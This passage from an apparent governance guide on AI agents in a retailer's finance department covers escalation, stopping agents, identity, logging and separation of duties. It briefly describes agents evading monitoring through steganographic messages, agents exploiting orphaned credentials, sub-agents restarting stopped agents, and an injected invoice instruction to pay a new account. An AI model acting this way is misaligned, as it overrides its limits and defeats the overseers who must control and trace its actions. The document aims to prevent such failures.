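The 2020 revision keeps responsibility for managing risk with management, however much help the specialists give. This deals with the blurring, at least on paper, but it doesn't give a risk manager the status to be heard. The retailer can do more about that by letting the risk manager pause any agent without asking its owner. Internal audit could also check how many of the risk team's last 20 objections changed anything. If none did, either every objection was wrong or the team is being ignored.

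An agent that monitors other agents belongs with whoever uses its findings. If the head of accounts payable uses one to catch duplicate payments, it is part of running the process. If the risk manager uses it to check on accounts payable, it is a specialist's tool. Internal auditors can use one in their tests, but accounts payable should not rely on it daily, because the auditors would then be operating a control they have to examine. COSO accepts that generative AI can help govern generative AI. The monitoring agent still needs a named owner, preferably not the owner of the agents it monitors, and the retailer should not count it as a separate "line". A later section covers how reliable such checks are.

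### Reporting to a department or to a central team

A company with more than a few agents has to decide where to place them in its reporting structure. That decision rests mostly on argument, because there is little evidence about which structure leads to fewer errors.

Agents can report to the department they serve, as BNY's payment agents do, which puts them under people who know the work. The head of accounts payable will recognize a suspicious invoice and already has to answer for supplier payments. But every department ends up with its own tools, logs and idea of acceptable risk. If a model update makes the customer service agent ignore its instructions, accounts payable may not find out until its own agent does the same. Some departments will also have nobody who can tell whether an engineer's explanation makes sense.

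A central AI team is better at all of that, because it can keep one register, require the same logs everywhere, test a new model once for every department and stop all the agents that use it. But it won't know whether a 1% price tolerance is too loose or too strict. It also tends to end up owning everything, so it runs out of time, as the previous section described. Departments then wait months for small changes or build agents without telling it. Worst of all, accounts payable may start to treat a wrong payment as the AI team's problem.

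Reporting to both should combine the department's knowledge of the work with the central team's knowledge of the technology. But this structure also makes it easiest for each team to assume that the other is handling a problem, as happened in the refund case. The remedy is to divide the decisions by subject. The department decides what the agent is for, what it may spend and whether its results are good enough. The central team decides which models and connections the company allows, how it keeps logs and when an update is ready. Either team can stop the agent, but both must agree to restart it after a fault.

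This last arrangement is probably best for a large company, provided the department's owner remains the one person accountable for the results. A firm with three agents can manage with departmental owners and one engineer they all trust.

### When one agent directs others

Some agents, often called orchestrators, supervise other agents. An orchestrator receives a goal, divides it into tasks, assigns these to other agents, and checks and combines what they return. COSO's examples of AI work include pulling figures from ledgers, running reconciliations, assigning follow-up tasks, escalating exceptions and compiling everything for a person to review.

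Software cannot bear consequences at any level of an organization chart, even when a supervising agent has subordinates and a boss, as a middle manager does. A higher position only gives it more ways to cause trouble. If accountability stopped at the supervising agent, the people above it could say they had delegated the work, and the people below it could say they had followed instructions.

Suppose the retailer's head of financial reporting owns a supervising agent that prepares the month-end accounts. To finish sooner, the supervising agent tells the accounts-payable agent to clear every open invoice by Friday. The accounts-payable agent schedules £38,000 of payments, some of them three weeks early. The invoices are all genuine and the total is within the daily limit, but the retailer has less cash than it planned.

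The head of financial reporting must answer for the instruction, because that person's agent issued it and nobody had forbidden the agent to change payment dates. The head of accounts payable must explain why the other agent complied, since its written role permits payment only on the due date. Each could have prevented what their agent did. The retailer can avoid a long argument between them by deciding beforehand that the supervising agent's owner answers for the combined result, including the work of any agents the supervising agent starts. The owner should also approve the list of agents it may direct. The section on tracing actions covers how to keep the supervising agent from passing on permissions it does not have.

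The owner may not learn enough from reading the agents' messages to each other. Reid and colleagues examine failures in which agents' communication drifts beyond what people can understand, or in which agents evade monitoring by hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text (steganographic coordination). The owner should therefore give more attention to effects that the agents cannot disguise, such as payments the bank has sent.

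### An escalation rule

COSO asks firms to define who must hear about incidents, changes and limitations, and how quickly. The people named also need deputies, because agents keep working during breaks, weekends and holidays. The retailer's rule might look like this.

| Trigger | Who must respond | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice outside the agent's role, such as one with new bank details | Accounts clerk | End of the next working day | The invoice stays unpaid and goes to the head of accounts payable |
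| One wrong payment, or 20 escalated invoices in a day | Head of accounts payable | Two hours | The software pauses the agent and alerts the deputy, then the finance director |
| A payment above a limit, or signs of fraud or a hidden instruction | Head of accounts payable, financial controller and security officer on call; the software pauses the agent at once | 30 minutes | The security officer's deputy withdraws the agent's access |
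| A possible loss above £80,000, a data leak, or the same fault in several agents | Finance director and chair of the risk committee | Four hours | The chief executive takes over; the board hears within a day in any case |

In every row, no money moves if nobody responds. Many approval systems instead treat a request as approved once the deadline passes, which suits a holiday request better than an invoice with new bank details.

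The payment system protects the retailer by holding each payment until the next working day. A two-hour deadline alone would not limit the loss, because the agent could schedule its full £40,000 within minutes. If the bank sends the payments at ten each morning, the important deadline is ten o'clock, and the system should keep the agent's payments out of that batch while any serious escalation is open.

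Some triggers should require more than one failure. In COSO's forecasting example, the firm retrains the model or returns to an earlier version only after its errors exceed the tolerance for two periods in a row, since one bad month may be chance. But a single payment above a hard limit is enough to act on, because the payment system should have made it impossible.

A deputy needs the same authority, access and training as the person they replace. If an owner and a deputy are each unreachable one day in ten, both will usually be unreachable more often than the one day in a hundred that chance would predict, because people tend to be away at the same times. Both may well be away between Christmas and New Year, for example. The retailer should compare their calendars and occasionally send a test alert on a day when they are likely to be hard to reach.

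Staff also need a way to raise concerns about an agent without going through its owner. A clerk may notice that the head of accounts payable, whose bonus depends on automation, keeps closing complaints about the agent without reading them. The clerk should be able to report this to the risk manager or internal audit, and the rule should name both.

### Who may stop the agent

"Stopping" an agent can mean four different things, and they call for different people.

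A pause prevents new actions but leaves the agent's records and access in place. The engineer can build it into the harness around the model by having the harness check a switch before each action. Anyone who works with the agent, including the clerk, should be allowed to use that switch. A false alarm does little harm, since it delays about 80 invoices by a day and most are not due yet.

Withdrawing access cancels the agent's credentials, so the payment system rejects its requests even if the harness has failed or an attacker controls the model. The engineer and the security officer on call should each be able to do this without the owner's consent. They should pause the agent and save its records before withdrawing access, unless money or data is already leaving.

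Reversing the agent's work means cancelling scheduled payments, correcting the ledger and asking suppliers to return money. A hasty reversal can also do harm, for example by leaving 70 genuine suppliers unpaid because six payments were wrong. The head of accounts payable should decide what to reverse, with the controller's agreement, and people, rather than the agent that made the mistake, should carry out the reversal.

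The head of accounts payable also decides when to return to manual operation, but needs the finance director to supply the staff. At six minutes each, 80 invoices take eight hours, roughly a day's work for one full-time clerk. If the retailer abolished that post when it introduced the agent, it has nobody to do the work, and managers will be reluctant to stop the agent even when they should. The retailer could run accounts payable by hand for one day each quarter, which would give staff the practice in manual operation that the crew of Air France flight 447 lacked.

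Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. The owner can end a pause after recording the reason for it. If someone withdrew the agent's access, the controller and the central AI team, if there is one, must also agree to restore it.

### Stopping the agents it started

Suppose a supervising agent starts five agents and each of those starts five more. If an engineer stops only the supervising agent, the 30 others may still be working. They have their own credentials and instructions, and some may be waiting for a reply that will never come. One of them might have the job of restarting any agent that stops responding, and so restart the supervising agent.

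An order to stop an agent also has to stop any agents it started, and any that those agents started in turn. The system needs to record which agent started which, and an agent's credentials should expire when those of the agent that started it expire. The system also has to cancel scheduled jobs and queued messages, or the work will resume when they are processed. An engineer can test this by starting a harmless set of agents, stopping the top one and counting how many are still running a minute later.

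The chain may lead outside the company. If the retailer's agent has asked a haulier's agent to book lorries, the retailer can stop its own agent but can only ask the haulier to stop the other one, so the escalation rule should include the haulier's emergency number.

### Microsoft's draft code

The controls described so far work from outside the model, but developers can also try to train models to accept being stopped. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*) and appeared while Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

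The draft ranks the code first, the operator's policies second and users' preferences third. An operator is an organization or individual that builds products on the models, so the retailer would be one if it built its agent on them. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and once it is met, the model needs new authorization to continue or restart.

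Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that sub-agents must work under limits at least as strict as those on the agent directing them, and must honour shutdown instructions. Hennis adds that messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. Under that rule, the supervising agent's order to clear every invoice by Friday would not count as permission to pay early.

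The draft also requires a model to fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Suppose the month-end agent finds the ledger locked and could get in with another agent's password. Gibson describes a requirement that models stay strictly within the bounds operators request, so the agent should leave the accounts unfinished. This is the right priority, but it means a correctly behaving agent will sometimes leave work undone, and Hennis advises warning whoever runs the service desk about this. The retailer should also change its escalation rule so that an unfinished task triggers it. Otherwise, the accounts may be late.

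Microsoft was not using the draft code to train its models when it published the draft. It planned to revise the text towards the end of the year, after a six-week consultation, and use the new version to guide development from 2027. The code applies only to MAI models, not to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so a firm that buys an agent through Microsoft has to ask which model the agent runs on. In the draft, Microsoft describes the code as a "north star" and does not guarantee present performance.

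Hennis recommends treating the code as evidence rather than as a control, which seems right. The retailer can use the code to design tests, such as telling an agent to stop after 50 invoices and checking whether it processes a 51st left in the mailbox. Even if the agent passes every time, the engineer needs to be able to cancel its credentials, because that works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

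## Tracing each action to an agent and a person

An engineer can cut off an agent by cancelling its credentials, but only if the agent has its own. If an accounts-payable agent logs in with a clerk's password, cancelling the password also locks out the clerk, and any wrong payment the agent makes appears in the records under the clerk's name.

After a wrong payment, an investigator needs to know both which agent caused it and on whose authority the agent acted, because neither answer reveals the other. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. In the month-end example, the records might prove that the accounts-payable agent scheduled £38,000 of payments, but not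 that another agent had told it to.

### How the answers get lost

Shared credentials hide which agent acted. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a hurried team that runs a procurement agent on an existing service account, a login meant for software. Two weeks later, auditors find orders placed without competition and changes to suppliers' bank details. The evidence is a mix of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs. If other programs use the same account, the company can't show that the agent made the changes.

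An agent's name can also cover many running copies. Flanagan reports that engineers at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish software from a running instance of it. A retailer running five copies of its agent needs one identifier for the agent and another for each copy, because one copy may have processed a malicious invoice that the others did not.

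When an agent serves several people, it can be unclear whose authority it used. Suppose two buyers may each order up to 100 garden chairs. One asks the purchasing agent for 60 and the other for 50, and the agent combines the requests into a single order for 110 to get a discount. Neither buyer could have authorized that order alone. The log has to show who asked for each part, and the retailer has to decide beforehand whether the limit applies to each request or to the combined order.

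Sometimes no single action causes the problem. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with agents in four business systems. When a sale closed, the agents booked the revenue, bought the outside services needed to fulfil the contract, and updated the sales staff's commission. Every action was authorized, and nobody noticed a problem for nine months. An internal audit then found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the margin on the sale after outside costs.

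Acciarri and Sullivan, who work for the accounting firm PwC, don't name the company, and the case may be hypothetical. It still shows why an investigator can learn more by asking who was responsible for the profit on each sale than by asking which agent did it. The person responsible would need to follow a sale through all four systems, which is much easier if every system records the same transaction number.

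### Three ways to give an agent access

A log's contents depend largely on how the agent accesses the system. Suppose a clerk, Maya Chen, uses an agent to schedule a £640 payment, or the agent schedules it without being asked.

| Arrangement | Entry in the payment log | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the clerk's login | Maya Chen scheduled £640 | Whether the clerk or the agent did it |
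| The agent acts for the clerk under its own identity | Agent AP-07, run 5512, scheduled £640 for Maya Chen under permission 8841 | Whether the clerk asked for exactly this payment, unless the log includes the request |
| The agent has standing authority | Agent AP-07, run 5513, scheduled £640 under role version 2 | Who approved the role, unless the firm keeps a register |

Giving an agent an employee's login is the quickest option to set up. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common pattern and warns that it undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it. Maya Chen could truthfully deny making a payment but have no way to prove it, and a dishonest clerk could make a payment and blame the agent.

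Firms are most tempted to let an agent use an employee's login when the agent is a computer-use agent, which operates a screen and browser as a person would. IMDA notes that these agents don't need a purpose-built connection to each system, so a firm can let one work in an employee's open session. The firm can keep the agent's actions distinct from the employee's by creating a separate account for the agent.

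Programs that act on a user's behalf usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a program obtain a token with limited permissions instead of a password. With an extension called token exchange, the token can name the program that is acting, the person whose authority it is using, and any earlier programs in the chain. In a comment on NIST's post, the identity company Atsign describes the resulting log entry as "Alice's agent acted on Alice's authority", whereas a shared login would have recorded only that Alice did it.

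Standing authority suits the accounts-payable agent because it usually works without a request from an employee. The people who approved its role are responsible for what it does. The log therefore has to record which version of the role was in force, since an entry such as "AP-07 paid £640" identifies the agent but no person.

Some agents need both kinds of authority. The accounts-payable agent could process invoices on its own authority and answer clerks' questions about them on the clerks' authority. It should record which authority it used for each action, because confusing the two can let a clerk do things through the agent that the clerk isn't allowed to do directly.

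### Narrowing authority along a chain

When an agent passes work to another agent, the authority it passes on should shrink or stay the same. A simple rule is:

new agent's permissions = delegator's permissions ∩ new agent's role ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions found in every set survive. The month-end accounts show how this works.

1. The head of financial reporting may read the whole ledger and post adjustments of up to £10,000 each.
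2. The head asks the month-end agent to prepare October's accounts. The agent's role caps adjustments at £1,000, so it receives permission to read the ledger and post adjustments of up to £1,000 until Friday at 6 p.m.
3. The month-end agent starts a second agent to compare supplier balances. Comparing requires no changes, so this reconciliation agent receives read-only access to the supplier accounts for one hour.
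4. The reconciliation agent finds a £400 difference and tries to post a correction. The ledger checks its permission and rejects the entry, even though the month-end agent could have posted it.
5. The reconciliation agent reports the difference, and the month-end agent posts the correction. The ledger checks that agent's permission again before accepting the entry, and records the chain back to the head of financial reporting.

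The ledger must itself check the agent's permission at each privileged action, meaning one that moves money, changes a record or opens restricted data. It must do so using a token that the agent cannot alter. Repeated checks are needed because a permission can become invalid within hours if an engineer withdraws it or the person who granted it changes jobs. NIST points to a draft specification called Transaction Tokens, which aims to carry this information along a chain and help ensure that authority narrows as it passes down.

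When an agent with a spending limit starts other agents, the system must divide that limit among them or count all their spending against one shared total. Otherwise, a month-end agent allowed to spend £1,000 in total could start five agents with a £1,000 limit each, and together they could spend £5,000 without any of them exceeding its own limit.

Persona (2026) argues that a chain must start with a person or organization sponsoring the agent, and that every later link depends on having verified that sponsor's identity. Persona sells identity checks, but it has a point. If a thief logs in as the head of financial reporting, every later token will be valid and the wrong person will appear in every log entry.

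### The confused deputy

Narrowing fails if an agent uses its greater authority to carry out a request from someone with less. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. The folder also held a file of the company's billing records. A user who couldn't write to the folder told the compiler to save some output there under the billing file's name. The compiler had permission, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

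Here is the same failure at the retailer:

1. A buyer promises a supplier early payment, but buyers have no permission to change payment dates.
2. The buyer asks the accounts-payable agent to move a £1,500 payment from the 30th to tomorrow.
3. The agent asks the payment system to make the change.
4. The payment system checks the agent's permission to schedule payments, finds it valid and sends the money early.

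The agent's written role allows payment only on the due date, but that restriction is in its instructions, and the payment system does not check it. Each system worked as designed. The log shows an authorized agent scheduling a payment within its limits and does not mention the buyer.

To prevent this, the harness should attach the buyer's permissions to any action that begins with the buyer's request, and the payment system should require both the buyer and the agent to have permission. The same rule would have stopped the month-end agent's order to clear every invoice by Friday, since that agent had no permission to change payment dates. The harness should attach the permissions, rather than the model, because a persuasive message can sway the model.

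If the agent could act only with the permissions of whoever wrote to it, it could never pay a supplier's invoice, because the invoice carries no authority inside the retailer. The retailer should therefore treat the invoice as a claim. The authority to pay comes from the order a buyer placed, the delivery the warehouse confirmed and the role the head of accounts payable approved. If an invoice includes the instruction "pay this today to a new account", none of those three supports the request, and the payment system should reject it.

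### The agent register

The agent register links an identifier such as AP-07 to the people responsible for the agent and the documents about it. ABT Labs, a little-known publisher, gives one of the more explicit lists of fields: a unique identifier, a named owner, an accountable executive, an operating mode, a risk tier, the permitted systems and actions, and a status. It adds the rule "No registry entry means no credentials". No published test supports the list, but the rule is sensible because it makes people register an agent before it can do anything.

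An investigator also needs versions and dates. This is how the accounts-payable agent's entry might change over nine months.

| Field | Creation, 2 March | New owner, 1 July | Retirement, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AP-07 | AP-07 | AP-07, never reused |
| Purpose | Match invoices and schedule payments | Unchanged | Work moved to a new agent, AP-11 |
| Business owner | Head of accounts payable | The new head, who has signed the role | The new head, for questions about past payments |
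| Technical owner | Automation engineer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Accountable executive | Finance director | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Type of authority | Standing, under role version 1 | Standing, under role version 2 | None |
| Systems and limits | Mailbox, ledger and payment system; £40,000 a day | Unchanged | None |
| Risk grade | Medium | Medium, reviewed | Closed |
| Model and instructions | Model release A, instructions version 1 | Model release A, instructions version 9 | Model release B, instructions version 14 |
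| Credentials | Two keys, identified by number | Both replaced | All cancelled and tested |
| Authority ends | 2 September | 2 September | Ended |
| Status | Active | Active | Retired |

The register should keep the old values with their start and end dates. If the new owner's name replaces the old one, the new head will appear to have been responsible for a payment made in May.

Suppose the first head of accounts payable leaves on 26 June. The engineer sets the agent's status to "every action needs approval", and the finance director approves its payments until the new head signs for the role on 1 July. Each payment made while the agent has no owner is therefore recorded with its approver's name. In September, the new head renews the agent's authority for another six months.

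When the agent is retired, the engineer cancels both keys and tries to log in with each to confirm that it fails. This check is worth a few minutes because NIST warns that agents pursuing a goal may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. An agent that is still running could use a forgotten key in this way. The retired agent's entry stays in the register for as long as anyone may ask about the payments.

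### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to demonstrate, with commercially available products, how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project would produce a practice guide for organizations.

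Booth and colleagues listed five areas to explore. Firms should be able to tell agents from people, control what each agent may do, link agents to the users who delegate authority to them, connect actions to the agent that took them, and track where an agent's prompts and data came from. An investigator needs to know which agent took an action and which user delegated authority to that agent, and the list treats these as separate areas.

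The paper mostly raised questions. These included whether an agent's identity details should be permanent or last only for a task, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to make logs of actions and intentions tamper-proof. Another was how a firm can tell whether a user is allowed to see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources. For example, a store manager may be allowed to see the store's wage bill and its staff rota, but an agent that combines them could reveal what one colleague earns.

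The project covers only agents inside an enterprise, where the firm controls both the agents and the systems they use, and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. It would help the retailer with its month-end agent, but not with an unknown supplier's sales agent.

The comment period closed on 2 April, and the paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Drawing partly on those responses, NIST concluded in its August post that many firms were repeating old mistakes: sharing credentials, using keys that rarely expire, granting broad access, running agents on employees' local accounts, and relying too heavily on people to approve requests. NIST also found that firms and identity vendors agree that agents need their own identifiers and credentials.

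The respondents differed more over what to build. SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, wanted the demonstration to compare OAuth delegation with a system in which the agent carries credentials that define what it may do. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026), written for the password company 1Password, argued that agent identity is a set of problems rather than a single one. Companies answering a separate NIST request about agent security raised similar points. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), they agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Most of these companies sell identity products, so they have a commercial interest in promoting more identity technology.

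NIST has since produced supporting material but no practice guide. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. A second post on agents, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October. In November, Galluzzo still described the demonstration as planned. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as "Soliciting Comments" and reports that the centre has published a summary of the responses and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper wrote "AI".)

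Other standards are just as unsettled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares competing drafts for authorizing agents, two of which independently took the name AAuth. A firm that needs an agent this year can't wait for these drafts to be settled, but it can still give each agent its own account and short-lived tokens, which OAuth already supports, and avoid products whose logs it can't export.

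### Reconstructing one payment

The best way to test all these records is to ask, as Acciarri and Sullivan suggest, whether the firm could reconstruct a randomly chosen agent transaction from initiation to recording, across every system involved.

The reviewer should choose the payment from the bank statement rather than the agent's log, because some payments may be missing from the log. For example, the reviewer might choose a payment of £1,840 made to a furniture supplier on 15 October.

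| What the reviewer asks | What the records show | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who requested the goods? | A garden buyer ordered them for £1,825 on 22 September | Purchase order, under the buyer's own login |
| Did they arrive? | The warehouse confirmed delivery on 6 October | Delivery record, under a login that 12 people share |
| Who prepared the payment? | AP-07, run 20931, matched the invoice on 14 October | Agent log, with the invoice and each tool call |
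| Who approved it? | Nobody approved it individually; role version 2 allows up to £2,000 an order | Role signed by the head of accounts payable and the financial controller |
| Who recorded it? | AP-07 posted the ledger entry; the bank sent the money the next day | Ledger and bank statement |
| Which model ran? | Release B, unchanged since 20 September | Agent log and the supplier's notice of the update |
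| Which instructions applied? | Version 12, in force since 3 October | Version history, with the name of whoever approved the change |
| Which permissions applied? | A tolerance of 1% or £20, whichever is less, and £40,000 a day | Payment system's settings on 14 October |

The amount passes, because the invoice was within the tolerance and the agent's payments that day came to £31,200. The approval is also valid, but the reviewer should record that the head of accounts payable approved a rule allowing the agent to make this payment and never saw the payment itself. Listing the head as "approver" would wrongly imply that the head had checked it.

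The failure is in the warehouse, where twelve people share a login, so nobody can establish who confirmed that the furniture arrived. The agent relied on that confirmation, and even a perfect record of the agent's work would not show who gave it. Firms that start by logging their agents may well find that the people who work alongside the agents are harder to trace.

The log has to capture the inputs, tool calls and results at the time, because running the agent again wouldn't replace them. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old release. Asking the agent why it paid would produce a new explanation, not a memory of the old run. Each version of the instructions has to be kept too. If the engineer edits them in place, the October wording will be gone by January, and nobody will know whether the agent broke a rule or followed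 a bad one.

The reviewer should also work in the other direction, choosing a payment from the agent's log and checking that it appears in the ledger and the bank's records. This finds payments that the agent recorded but never made. A firm that needs three weeks and four departments to explain one payment has a problem with tracing, even if the payment turns out to be correct.

### What auditors need as evidence

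The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for audits of US listed companies. Its standard on evidence, AS 1105, requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence, meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. The international standard, ISA 500, uses the same phrase. When auditors rely on information the company produced, AS 1105 requires them to test either the information's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them.

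An agent's log is information the company produced, and even a detailed log is weak evidence if the agent or its engineer can edit it. The retailer should send each entry immediately to storage that neither of them can change. It can also include in each entry a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. The fingerprints reveal changes to the log but not actions that were never logged, which is another reason to compare the log with the bank statement.

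AS 2201, the standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting, describes a walkthrough similar to the payment test. The auditor follows a transaction from its origin through the company's systems until it appears in the financial records. Under the standard, auditors cannot conclude that a control works just by asking people whether it does. An agent's account of its own behaviour surely deserves no more weight than an employee's.

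These standards don't prescribe a log format for AI agents, so the firm and its auditor have to agree on one. They should do so before the financial year starts, because the firm can't create missing logs afterwards. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs of high-risk systems would also be too short, because an auditor who tests a February payment the following January needs records that are 11 months old.

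### Where privacy and volume limit logging

Keeping everything would make it easiest to reconstruct what happened, but an agent's log can reveal much more about people than an ordinary transaction record. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. That instruction reveals far more about the person than a list of the websites visited would. The retailer's refund agent will similarly collect accounts of illness, divorce and debt from customers explaining late returns.

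Data protection law in the UK and the EU requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The retailer can comply and still run its audit by keeping two kinds of record. A short record of each action would list the agent, the run, the authority, the versions and the result, and the retailer could keep it for as long as its financial records. It could store the full conversation separately, let only a few people read it, and delete it sooner unless someone has opened an investigation. Once the conversation is deleted, a reviewer could still see who authorized a refund but perhaps not why the agent paid it.

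Outside companies need even less information. A haulier has to know that the retailer authorized a booking, but not which clerk asked for it, so the retailer can send a reference number that only its own staff can match to a name. Logs should also leave out passwords and access keys, which NIST says firms often leave there unprotected.

The volume of text to store is manageable, at least for payments. Suppose each of the retailer's 80 daily invoices takes ten passes through the agent's loop, and each pass involves 80 kilobytes of text. The total is 64 megabytes a day, or 16 gigabytes over 250 working days, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. A company whose customer service agents handle a million conversations of the same length each day would produce 800 gigabytes daily and about 290 terabytes a year. Each pass usually repeats the text of earlier ones, so storing each piece only once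 would reduce these totals considerably.

A company of that size could keep the short record for every action, and the full text of every conversation that moved money or changed an account. It could keep the full text of only a random sample of the other conversations. It would be unable to reconstruct some harmless exchanges, and occasionally one that a customer later complains about. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the chatbot moved no money and changed no account, but the customer won damages for what it had told him. A company whose agents give advice that customers rely on should keep the full text of those conversations too, at least until the deadline for a claim passes.

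## Separating duties among agents and people

A firm can trace a wrong payment only if whoever made it could not also change the records. Finance departments therefore use separation of duties, which means dividing a process so that no single party can conceal its own errors or fraud.

### The four duties

Accountants usually divide a transaction into four duties. Authorization is approving it. Custody is controlling the asset, such as stock in a warehouse or money in a bank account. Record-keeping is entering the transaction in the books, and reconciliation is comparing the books with the asset, for example by checking the ledger against the bank statement.

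Suppose a shop assistant takes £50 from the till. If the assistant only has custody of the cash, the till will be £50 short of the books that evening. An assistant who also keeps the books can record a false £50 refund to make them match the till. An assistant who reconciles the two can report that they matched even if they didn't. When different people hold these duties, an assistant can still take the money but needs someone else's help to hide the theft.

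Separation also catches honest mistakes, which matter more with AI agents. An agent that mistakes a supplier's credit note for an invoice will pay the supplier money that the supplier owes the organization. If the same agent later reconciles the supplier's account, it may well misread the credit note again and find nothing wrong.

### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses at its Singapore futures subsidiary. Nick Leeson, the subsidiary's general manager, was supposed to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which Barings considered low-risk. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarizes the official inquiry, he spent two and a half years making unauthorized bets on Japanese shares and bonds. He also controlled the back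 office that processed the paperwork for his trades, which let him alter the number and details of the trades and move the losses into secret accounts.

Hansard (1995), the record of the UK Parliament, reports that the losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and had reached £827 million after the collapse. Closing the remaining positions raised the total to £927 million, while the group's recorded capital was about £350 million. The bank's draft accounts for 1994 had shown a profit of £102 million.

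Barings' internal auditors had found the weakness in August 1994. According to IIA-Australia, Australia's professional body for internal auditors, they told senior management that Leeson's control of both offices was an excessive concentration of power and recommended taking the back office away from him. Management left him in charge of both, and the subsidiary's external auditor then judged its controls satisfactory.

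A separate back office would have made the losses much harder to hide, but Barings had other chances to find them. The London office kept sending money to Singapore without matching the requests to known trades. Managers believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients, but didn't ask why those clients had provided only about £31 million in collateral. A separate back office would have helped only if its staff had checked the figures.

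### Two keys

Computer scientists had adopted separation of duties by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder called it separation of privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and credited the observation to Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because its owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organizations, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use the same arrangement for safe-deposit boxes.

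In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, while companies mainly need to stop people, including authorized staff, from corrupting their data. In their model, staff can change important data only through approved programs that keep it consistent, and the company separates duties by dividing each process among different people. In their purchasing example, different people authorize the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorize the payment, so the records match reality unless some of these people conspire.

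Clark and Wilson's most basic rule was that anyone who can create or certify a transaction program must not be able to run it on live data. The rule suits AI agents well, because an agent's instructions determine much of what such a program used to determine. However, the instructions can change far more often than a company might certify a payment program, since an engineer can rewrite them in an afternoon and certification might happen once a year.

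### Rules by role and rules by transaction

A firm can separate duties by role or by transaction. Under a role rule, for example, nobody who can place orders may ever approve payments. An auditor can check this just by reading the list of permissions, but the firm needs enough staff to fill every role, including during holidays.

A transaction rule lets the same person hold both permissions but not use both on the same item. Two accountants can each prepare and approve payments, as long as neither approves a payment they prepared. This suits a small team better, but the software has to record who did what to each payment.

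Nash and Poland, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, found a dynamic rule of this kind in commercial use. The mechanisms in the US Defense Department's security criteria could not enforce the rule on their own, but a company could implement it efficiently. Nash and Poland also described a widely used product that separated duties in financial transactions sensibly but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules. The 1987 model therefore helps a firm identify what to worry about, but it works poorly as a checklist.

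Rules that require different parties to prepare and approve a transaction should treat all copies of an agent as one party. If one copy prepares a payment and another approves it, they appear in the log under different run numbers, but both have the same instructions, and the same person can change those instructions. The rules should also treat an agent acting on an employee's request as the same party as that employee. Otherwise, a clerk could prepare a payment and have an agent approve it.

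### What the agent can do

Agents need separation of duties at three levels: permissions, configuration and ownership. At the permissions level, an agent that pays suppliers should not be able to add new ones, and software other than the agent has to enforce this.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested whether instructions would be enough by telling three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models then judged 150 cases five times each and together permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

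Jing also built an alternative with four separate parts. A planner drafts an action, a gate with fixed rules decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval covers only the exact action the gate examined and can be used only once. Across 313 test cases, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7% with the full system.

Part of the reduction came from adding a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer and lowered the rate from 30.8% to 7.7%. Jing also worked alone and tested his own design, using computer commands rather than payments. The results are better evidence against relying on instructions than for this particular division of duties.

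### Who can change it

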